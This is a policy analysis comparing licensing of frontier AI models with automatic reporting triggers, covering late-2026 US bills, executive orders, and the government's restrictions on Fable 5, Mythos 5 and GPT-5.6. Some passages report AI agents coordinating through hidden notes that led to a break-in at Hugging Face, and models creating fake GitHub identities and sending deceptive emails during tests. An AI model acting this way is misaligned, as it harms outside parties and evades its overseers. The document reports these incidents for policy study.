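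Later proposals were more specific. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 was a model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. According to Mowshowitz, it combined permits for training and release with hardware monitoring, emergency powers, whistleblower protections, and civil and criminal liability. Blumenthal and Hawley's 2025 bill, which MIRI criticized, would have barred developers from releasing models trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in a federal testing program.

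None of these proposals became law.

### Three federal bills of late 2026

Congress returned to the idea after the AI incidents of summer 2026. Of the three main bills, only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. A news release carried by Targeted News Service dates its introduction to December 3. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, which they released on December 2. The FRONTIER Act is a revised version of a bill from July. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues describe how they differ:

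| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organizations |
| Condition for release | Approval | Meeting safety standards set by the government | No binding federal safety standard |
| Default if no one objects | May not release | May release a model that meets the standards | May release |

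Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, although it does not require a license. A law with a demanding standard can block a model without a license, and can be stricter than a law that requires approval but sets a low standard. The SAFE AI Act would also apply earlier than the MONITOR Act's release approval, since its evaluators would test models before internal use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

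The draft's main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after the president signed the bill. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a capability that needed 10^26 operations at signing would need only about 7 × 10^24 by then. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes that power as targeted, for "serious and immediate danger". It would not replace routine testing before the other measures began.

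The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The July version used a threshold of 10^26 operations and tests of revenue and spending to decide which developers it covered. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the act, has not formally joined the revised bill, and the SAFE AI Act is now the only one of the three bills with a sponsor from each party.

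The July bill includes a stop power that puts the burden of proof on the government. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a developer that received an emergency order could ask for an expedited hearing, where the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to the federal district court in Washington and appeal from there. Willful violations would be crimes, and ignoring an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, ten thousand times New York's daily penalty for failing to file a company statement.

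That version also made the emergency order the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would therefore have limited the government as well as developers, at a time when officials were already vetting models in what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, raises a similar concern about a draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers, which he considers much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He says the draft would arguably make it legally harder to block a dangerous release than it is now.

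The July FRONTIER Act also barred states from imposing new substantive duties on developers over catastrophic risks from frontier AI. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. The separate Senate draft from September would override them, and Stan reports that it would also place a duty of care on AI companies.

For the MONITOR Act, the choice of evaluator could matter as much as the approval requirement. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) comments on a different blueprint that also combines a check before release with private assessors. It warns that the check would be only as strong as CAISI, which would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Since there are only about five frontier developers, it suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new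 private assessment industry. This favors the SAFE AI Act's design, as long as Congress pays for the evaluators. Private assessors may become more useful if the number of models grows as quickly as Kumar and Manning forecast.

### Approval and prohibition in MIRI's treaty

MIRI's draft international agreement, published in November 2025, sets far lower thresholds. A developer would need approval for a training run above 10^22 operations, and runs above 10^24 would be illegal. The agreement would start with a coalition led by the United States and China, and members would track AI chips to check compliance.

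At 40% utilization, a single server with eight H100 chips would reach 10^22 operations in about five weeks. At the prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024, the computing would cost about $7,000, which university groups and small companies could afford, so they would have to apply too. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations and would have needed approval. Llama 3.1 405B took about 40 times the permitted maximum.

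MIRI's plan would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, whatever evidence of safety a developer offered. Below that limit, approval would mainly let the coalition confirm that a run matched what the developer had declared and would stay under the limit. Better training methods would make both thresholds less effective, so the agreement would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer. The plan makes sense if, as MIRI believes, large training runs are too dangerous for any evaluator to clear with today's methods, but it goes much further than the case for licensing requires.

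### The argument for requiring approval

The argument for licensing starts from the premise that some harms are irreversible. When Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx, pharmacies could stop selling it. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and a later order to withdraw the model will not delete those copies. Nor will it recover stolen weights, or instructions for a pathogen that a model has already given someone. The premise is weaker for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off. Even then, an attack on a hospital or power grid might be over before anyone knew which model had helped.

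The second premise is that developers have reasons to test too little. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and three more months of testing would remove the danger but cost the company $2 billion in lost sales. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the testing is worthwhile for society. But the company can lose no more than the $50 billion it is worth, so its expected loss from skipping the testing is at most $500 million. On financial grounds alone, it would release the model without the extra testing.

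Supporters of regulation make the same point from experience. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, cites the failure to regulate social media and calls for truly independent monitors inside AI companies. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies accuse AI companies of not being fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. Both want stricter laws, and large developers do spend heavily on tests that no law requires. But developers are most likely to cut voluntary testing when a rival is about to release a better model. The liability rules in the SAFE AI Act would make developers pay for more of the harm their models cause, but can't make a company pay more than it has.

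The last premise is that developers will produce the evidence only if they need approval. Drug law offers some support. Between 1938 and 1962, companies had to file evidence that new drugs were safe, but not that they worked. After Congress also required evidence of effectiveness, the FDA reviewed the drugs it had cleared under the old rules, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Companies had sold many of them for decades without good evidence that they worked, and had little reason to produce it until their permission to sell depended on it.

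A large fine for missing evidence could have a similar effect. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide revenue would be $600 million for a company earning $20 billion a year, less than the $2 billion the delay would cost in the example above. A company that cared only about money would rather pay the fine, unless it expected the Commission to withdraw the model too. If the fine were $3 billion and the company were sure to be caught, it would do the testing even without a licensing requirement. The third premise is therefore strongest where penalties are low or violations are hard to detect. Elsewhere, it supports making the developer prove its case, which a law can do without making every release wait for an official's approval.

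## How the United States has vetted new models since June 2026

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026, but federal officials had been vetting new models for six months. They relied on a voluntary executive order, export-control law and requests with no legal force.

### The order of June 2

In Executive Order 14409, President Trump directed security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, decides which models reach that level, and training compute is not a criterion.

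If a model qualifies, its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The developer and officials choose these partners together. Partners such as power companies and banks can then use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their systems before the public gets it. The order sets no time limit on the partners' early access. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14 days.

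Under the White House text of the order, nothing in "this section" authorizes a mandatory license, but this disclaimer doesn't stop officials from using powers they have under other laws. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. The first two big interventions came before the August 1 deadline for agencies to finish the benchmark and the rules for access.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

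On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. 9to5Mac, citing Axios, reported that the administration had tried and failed to stop the release.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a license before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

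The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell one company that it needs a license to export something. Officials thus imposed a licensing requirement, but on one company, after release and without published criteria. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that no such review was required, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

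The law probably did not allow this. Export rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, not the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It also notes that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country.

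The government's best reply is probably that foreign companies could distill the models, so access might eventually transfer the technology. The essay argues that this reply is unpersuasive because export rules don't treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though skilled people can reconstruct source code from the program. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, and the department withdrew the controls a week later.

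The factual basis was also weak, at least the part that became public. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

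Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outsiders agreed with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives said in an open letter that the threat was overstated. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those that other public models pose, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Officials may have had other evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence.

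On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organizations from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the list included over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline, so for a few days the only version available was Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, and only government-approved users had access to it. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

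In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. It also trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for reimposing it and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

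### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

Before Anthropic's dispute was over, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit its next model to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

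OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers. In a post that day, quoted by the Center for American Progress, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" but was the best path to a wide release within weeks.

CAISI, the federal testing center, evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with the Treasury secretary, the national cyber director and Lutnick, in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. The company released the model to the public on July 9, according to Quartz (2026).

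The table compares the three restrictions.

| Model | What the government did | Legal basis | Limited access | General access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Required a license for all foreign users | Export-control law, on a disputed reading | None | Restored July 1 |
| Mythos 5 | The same | The same | Over 100 US organizations from June 26 | Never offered |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI to limit its first customers | None needed, because OpenAI agreed | About 20 customers from June 26 | July 9 |

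GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days later than OpenAI had planned on launch day. The full delay may have been longer, because OpenAI had shown officials the model's capabilities before that day and might have launched earlier without those talks.

A restriction could also outlast its legal basis. On July 9, nine days after Lutnick lifted the export controls and their license requirement, Mythos 5 was still available only to a small group of American organizations. Anthropic was coordinating with the government to add the rest of its partners, including foreign ones.

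### Who chooses the partners

Before June, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who got early access to their strongest models. In mid-July, the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two unnamed people who said the government was taking over that decision. One said future releases to partners would need explicit government approval. The White House would reportedly grant approval through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws.

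The June order doesn't give officials such a veto. It describes the clearinghouse as a voluntary collaboration to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and distribute patches, and a separate clause lets developers "collaborate" with the government in choosing partners. If CNBC's sources were right, companies accepted the veto for other reasons, perhaps because they had seen what happened to Fable 5.

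The White House told CNBC that it did not approve releases, that any testing was voluntary, and that companies decided when and how widely to release their models.

### The unpublished framework

The administration said it finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials went through the final version with a group of companies at the White House, but they did not plan to publish it.

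Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed at or after that meeting. It reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but doesn't clearly define either condition. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that officials asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible. Several officials from different parts of the administration would review each model, and the developer would have to limit its employees' access to it during the 30 days.

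That last rule would partly address the risks of internal use, but it would apply only when a model was nearly ready to launch. Problems can begin earlier. In early May, for example, OpenAI's agents began leaving each other notes in an internal software repository while they were evaluating an unreleased model. This coordination led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from review. Some smaller developers of these models feared that customers would come to prefer closed models with apparent government approval. They also could not check whether they might qualify, because only companies in the process had seen the rules.

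The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News (2026), and Conner found the same in mid-October. The reasons for keeping the benchmark's questions secret don't apply to the definition of a covered model, the deadline for a decision or the criteria for trusted partners.

The NSA director currently both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. To separate these roles, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes that government-funded research centers with security clearances check the benchmark and that a civilian standards agency publish the criteria for partners. The added review would take time, but the centers already have the secure facilities and contracts they would need.

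### The accord and its December deadlines

On September 29, the White House announced a second executive order and an accord with the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord, which contained four commitments but no dates.

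The dates came on December 3, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
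| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

As of December 6, the commitments remained voluntary, and no deadline had passed. A company must hire an auditor by the end of December, but the accord sets no date for the auditor to finish any work. None of the five items involves submitting a model or waiting for permission to release it. They resemble the safety frameworks and audits in state law more than the vetting of GPT-5.6, and they add to that vetting without replacing it.

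In November, the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked staff at the government's testing center to report informally to a White House office. The center, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, was still officially an independent division of the Commerce Department, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Nobody has shown that the White House changed a test result. But the center had evaluated GPT-5.6, and Anthropic had cited the center's opinion that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Such findings carry less weight if the testers answer to the people negotiating with the companies.

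### Whether this amounts to licensing

When OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted," according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This was legally correct for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI could have ignored the request without breaking any law. It was not true of Fable 5 in June, when serving even one foreign customer without a license would have broken the department's order.

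Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favors free markets, called the emerging system a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, objected that appointees were deciding company by company: "No law. No process. No oversight." She wants a civilian agency to vet models openly. Americans for Responsible Innovation mainly objected to the secrecy.

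Anthropic supports giving the government a statutory power to block unsafe models, even though it was the company the government shut down. It objected that the June directive was not transparent, fair or based on technical facts, and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. OpenAI disliked the process but cooperated, and it got a faster result.

The critics are right about the practical effect. From late June, a leading developer that wanted a smooth launch had to satisfy officials first. But the qualifier "de facto" matters, because the pressure depended on what officials might do next and may have worked only on companies with a lot to lose. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI was also discussing a possible government ownership stake.

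### Whether it reduced cyber risk

Models that find flaws faster than people can fix them help attackers, so giving defenders a head start is sensible. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained that Anthropic's chief executive had alarmed Washington by describing Mythos as a cyber weapon, but conceded that there was "some truth to it". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concluded that early review might help agencies find vulnerabilities and possible misuses sooner, but warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would create a new target for hackers.

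Lutnick said Anthropic had made "significant progress" on the government's concerns, and Altman accepted that developers of powerful models need to be confident in their safety claims. The clearest public result is Anthropic's new classifier, which closed a gap in Fable's safeguards. If Anthropic and Stamos are right, though, attackers gained nothing from that gap that they couldn't get from other models. For GPT-5.6, neither OpenAI nor the government has published a list of what reviewers asked the company to change. There is also no public count of the flaws that trusted partners fixed during their head start, which would be the most direct evidence that the delay was worthwhile.

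The shutdown also forced security teams, which use models like Fable to find flaws in their own software, to rely on weaker tools for 18 days. The head start was also short. On July 17, eight days after GPT-5.6's general release, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which largely matched GPT-5.6 and Fable. "This is how you lose the AI race," Sacks wrote, warning that other countries would not follow American rules.

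Officials also focused on people misusing the models, while some of the summer's incidents involved models acting on their own. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its cyber tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and turned off key safeguards, so ordinary users would not have seen the same behavior. Still, a review that looks only for jailbreaks could easily miss this kind of unauthorized action.

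### Discretion compared with published rules

These events show that approval at officials' discretion can work quickly, since hundreds of millions of people lost access to a product within one evening because of a letter. But outsiders cannot easily tell a safety decision from a political one, because there is no published standard to compare it with. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a national security risk in a dispute over military uses of AI, Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Claude, and the company was suing. Commerce may have treated Anthropic more harshly because of this conflict, or only because Fable was already on sale when the department received the Amazon report.

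A licensing system with published standards might have produced a different result. After the shutdown, Anthropic and several partners began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. An authority bound by such a scale would have had trouble justifying the shutdown. But a licensing system might also have kept Fable 5 off the market on June 9, if officials who already opposed the release had been able to withhold approval.

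The length of the delays is a poor guide to how long licensing would take. Two cabinet secretaries and the national cyber director helped clear GPT-5.6, and they could not give the same attention to dozens of models a year. A permanent office would have more staff and a settled procedure, but developers would also have to wait in a queue. A right of appeal could have helped Anthropic by forcing the department to produce its evidence, although a hearing and a court case might easily have lasted longer than 18 days.

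A statute alone would not have fixed the summer's problems either. If Congress had required approval for every covered model but left the definition classified, the criteria for partners unwritten and the testers answerable to the White House, developers would have been legally required to wait but would have understood hardly better than in June what would satisfy the government.

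## Automatic triggers and prior approval compared

People who oppose licensing often prefer a law that automatically imposes a few duties, such as reporting, on the small number of companies that cross a published threshold. They expect this to cause less delay and favoritism than case-by-case approval, to need a smaller regulator and to burden fewer companies. They also hope to learn from the reports before anyone has to write a safety standard.

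Proposals in 2026 ranged from light rules to bans. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, hoped in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a Congress eager for heavy regulation and a president who could veto it would settle on light rules that address the core concerns. Senator Schiff wants approval before release, and MIRI wants to ban the largest training runs. The proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading developers, fall in between. Under OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026, the government would test the strongest models before release but could not block them. Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, would also let the government block models, though officials might have to go to court to do so.

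### Delay

Complying with a reporting trigger takes a developer almost no time, and an evaluation trigger adds only tests that leading developers mostly run already. Under prior approval, the developer must also wait for a reviewer to become available and then for the review to be completed.

That wait can be longer than the review. Suppose an authority has three evaluation teams and each needs six weeks per model, so they finish 26 models a year. Kumar and Manning's forecasts imply 12 to 42 new models a year above 10^26 operations. The teams could review 12 with time to spare, but if 42 arrive, 16 are still in the queue at the end of the first year, and the next developer to apply waits about 32 weeks for its review to start. Under an automatic trigger with the same three teams, all 42 models reach customers on time, but the government has not examined 16 of them.

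Supporters of approval reply that reporting alone does not prevent a dangerous release. A developer could truthfully notify the authority that its model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, then release the model the same day. Even Lorica (2026), who thinks an AI catastrophe unlikely and is wary of new rules, calls short delays to finish safety testing a reasonable compromise in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days late, which is tolerable, but a review as long as the FDA's usual ten months would outlast many models. The argument about delay therefore depends largely on whether an AI authority could keep its reviews to a few weeks.

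### Discretion and favoritism

An official who grants licenses can speed up a friend's application and delay a critic's. Recording a compute notice offers no such chance for favoritism because it involves no decision about the company.

This advantage disappears if the threshold is secret, as it is under the June 2026 order. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the classified criteria also don't go through the public comment that is usual for federal standards. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that groups from both left and right want the White House to publish its rules. According to Conner, outsiders can't tell whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The classified benchmark is formally a trigger, but it leaves officials about as much room for favoritism as a license would.

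A trigger law that let officials halt any model they considered dangerous would also bring back discretion and allow more orders like the one that shut down Fable 5. A license with published standards could be fairer in this respect, since every developer would have to meet the same test.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) suggests several limits on an agency's stop power. The agency could act only on listed violations: a missing report or evaluation, an evaluator who was biased or unqualified, an evaluator who had too little time or access, or a finding that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. That finding would have to come from the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluator, not from the agency's own view of the risk. The agency would have to sue to impose a fine or restriction. In an emergency, it could impose a temporary measure,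 which would lapse unless a court upheld it.

These rules protect a company from a hostile official, and an agency bound by them would have had great difficulty justifying the Fable shutdown. But they can also stop a well-informed official from acting. If the government's own cyber experts found a dangerous ability that the independent evaluator had missed, the strictest version would let the agency act on their finding only if it could also show that the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access.

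### Demands on the regulator

Experts are scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology estimates that a House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and expects hiring to be the main constraint at that level of funding because AI companies can pay more. Buying compute for tests would be comparatively cheap. Lorica also expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand these systems.

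A reporting trigger requires few staff to handle notices about training runs, but incident reports could take much more work. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) cites a report that companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their AI experiments went wrong. If one office received 20,000 reports a year and each took an hour to read, reading them would occupy about 11 full-time staff. A narrower definition of an incident would help, but agreeing on one can take years. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and that four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report.

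The savings also shrink once the authority can issue stop orders. To defend an order in court, officials need evidence at least as good as a reviewer would need to refuse a license, and they may have only days to gather it. Under licensing, the developer has to supply most of the evidence. A trigger therefore saves work mainly on models that turn out to be harmless. The saving is large if 40 of 42 models plainly need no further attention, but if half of them need a close look, the authority will need almost as many experts as a licensing office.

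### Who bears the burden

The number of companies regulated depends on the measure and the threshold, whether the law uses triggers or licensing. Anthropic proposes covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A licensing law with those conditions would cover the same companies, and fewer than the EU's reporting rule does.

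A trigger places less of a burden on each company than licensing does. Suppose a license application costs $10 million to prepare. A company earning $20 billion a year would spend 0.05% of its revenue on the application, while one earning $500 million would spend 2%. If a notice and basic tests cost $1 million, the smaller company would spend 0.2%. The Institute for Security and Technology describes required audits and pre-release tests as a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier. Whether such rules protect competition or entrench the largest companies depends on where the threshold is set and who pays.

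For this reason, large companies that ask for strict rules attract suspicion. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting to lock in its dominance. The financial conditions in Anthropic's proposal partly address this concern, because they exempt small rivals, including any that train a very dangerous model.

### Learning before setting a standard

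Starting with reports makes the most sense when nobody knows what a safe model looks like. A license needs a standard, and an early standard would have to rest on immature tests, whereas reporting can begin immediately. Bommasani and colleagues recommend policies that generate evidence, because the science of evaluating AI is weak. The Institute for Security and Technology considers published safety frameworks and transparency reports the part of OpenAI's plan most ready to put into law, since companies already produce them. There are not yet accepted ways to measure loss of control or how far AI has begun to improve itself.

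Early rules can be hard to undo. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told 80,000 Hours that he was skeptical of regulation but worried about how the AI revolution would turn out. His main concern was that society would lock itself into a bad arrangement and so cause the outcome it wanted to avoid. Ball has since joined OpenAI to build a frontier AI policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so he now works for a company that these laws would regulate.

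Bommasani and colleagues also think early choices last, but they conclude nearly the opposite, that risk assessment and safeguards should be built in from the start. Waiting can also make policy hard to change. If companies spend five years building products and data centers around unrestricted release, a later licensing law will face stronger opposition than one passed now.

Officials can also learn more from reports about some dangers than others. They can learn about cyberattacks from many small incidents, but the first informative case of an AI-assisted pathogen might be an epidemic. Information also has to lead to action at some point. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the company supported the state transparency laws but that transparency alone is no longer sufficient. A legislature that begins with reports could avoid putting off further action indefinitely by setting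 a date, or a level of measured capability, at which it must decide whether to add stronger duties.

### Harm before release

The incidents of summer 2026 exposed a weakness in any rule that takes effect at release. MacCarthy and Beier emphasize that the incidents happened during research, development and testing, before the public had access to the models. They want policymakers to oversee the creation of scientific protocols for AI research, like the rules other fields have for dangerous experiments. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, also argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view.

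This is a good objection to a trigger that waits for release, but it applies equally to a license that covers only release. If Congress had, in January 2026, required approval before release, OpenAI's agents could still have broken into Hugging Face while the company was evaluating an unreleased model. A compute trigger can take effect before training starts. It could require notice and security measures then, and reports of serious incidents later, during internal use. Lorica, though generally skeptical, would support requiring incident reports on internal models.

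Periodic reports can still leave months of risky internal use undisclosed. Anthropic proposes that companies publish a risk report every six months, including any internal model substantially riskier than those they offer customers. A company that published a report in June and began using such a model in July might not mention it until December. By then the model could have spent five months helping to design its successor. Anthropic would also require companies to report critical incidents within 15 days, but heavy internal use would not count as an incident unless something went wrong.

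The authority would need either the power to order a stop during development or a license that covers training or internal use to prevent the use itself. Both would require officials to judge a model before its developer had finished testing it.

### Orders that come too late

A late order matters more when the developer can't withdraw the model. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but it can't recall published weights. The case for prior approval is therefore much stronger for publishing weights, and a law could require permission only for that. Such a law would place the heaviest duty on open-weight developers, some of which are small, and it wouldn't address stolen weights or irreversible harm from a model on the developer's own servers.

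OpenAI's blueprint would rely on public disclosure and on liability for severe harms if a developer released a model against the evaluators' advice. The Institute for Security and Technology finds this workable for most risks but weakest for catastrophes, because a court judgment can't undo them.

### An illustrative break-even calculation

Suppose the delay from approval costs society $200 million per model, and 1% of models are dangerous. Suppose also that approval catches 20 percentage points more of the dangerous models than a trigger with a stop power does, for example 60% instead of 40%. These numbers are invented to illustrate the comparison.

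Out of 1,000 models, ten are dangerous, and approval catches two more of them than the trigger would. Delaying all 1,000 costs $200 billion, so each of those two catches must prevent at least $100 billion in harm to be worth the cost. In general, approval pays if:

harm averted per catch > cost of delay / (chance of danger × extra share caught)

Here, a disaster would have to cause $200 million / (0.01 × 0.20), or $100 billion, in harm to justify requiring prior approval. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so $100 billion corresponds to about 7,700 deaths. State laws define a catastrophe at a far lower level of harm, so a disaster could easily meet the legal definition and still be too small to justify prior approval on these numbers.

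The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Value | Harm averted per catch at which approval breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $200 million, 1%, 20 points | $100 billion |
| Cost of delay | $20 million | $10 billion |
| Cost of delay | $2 billion | $1 trillion |
| Chance that a model is dangerous | 0.1% | $1 trillion |
| Chance that a model is dangerous | 10% | $10 billion |
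| Extra dangerous models caught | 5 points | $400 billion |
| Extra dangerous models caught | 50 points | $40 billion |

Regulators also refuse some harmless models by mistake. Suppose they refuse 2% of the harmless models that the trigger would have let through, and each refusal costs society $10 billion in lost benefits. Of the 990 harmless models, about 20 never reach the public, at a cost of $198 billion. This nearly doubles the total cost and raises the break-even harm to $199 billion. The loss would be smaller if developers could correct the problem and apply again, or if customers could use a similar model from another company.

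Disagreements about the inputs multiply. Suppose a skeptic thinks that delay costs $1 billion per model, that 0.1% of models are dangerous and that approval catches 10 percentage points more of them. Approval is then worth the delay only if a dangerous model would cause more than $10 trillion in harm. A more worried person who estimates $200 million, 5% and 40 points gets a break-even figure of $10 billion. If both expect a dangerous model to cause $500 billion in harm, the skeptic will oppose licensing and the worried person will support it. Their break-even figures differ by a factor of 1,000, although neither made an arithmetic error or holds an absurd view on any single input.

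The choice between automatic triggers and prior approval is hard to settle with data. The cost of delay is the easiest input to estimate, though a company's lost sales overstate it if customers buy from a rival in the meantime. The chance that a model is dangerous is mostly a matter of judgment, because catastrophes of this kind have not yet happened. The extra share of dangerous models that licensing would catch depends partly on how good the licensing authority is. If its tests can't separate dangerous models from harmless ones, that share is close to zero and the wait is hard to justify, however great the potential harm. People who distrust officials may therefore oppose licensing even if they fear AI more than its supporters do.

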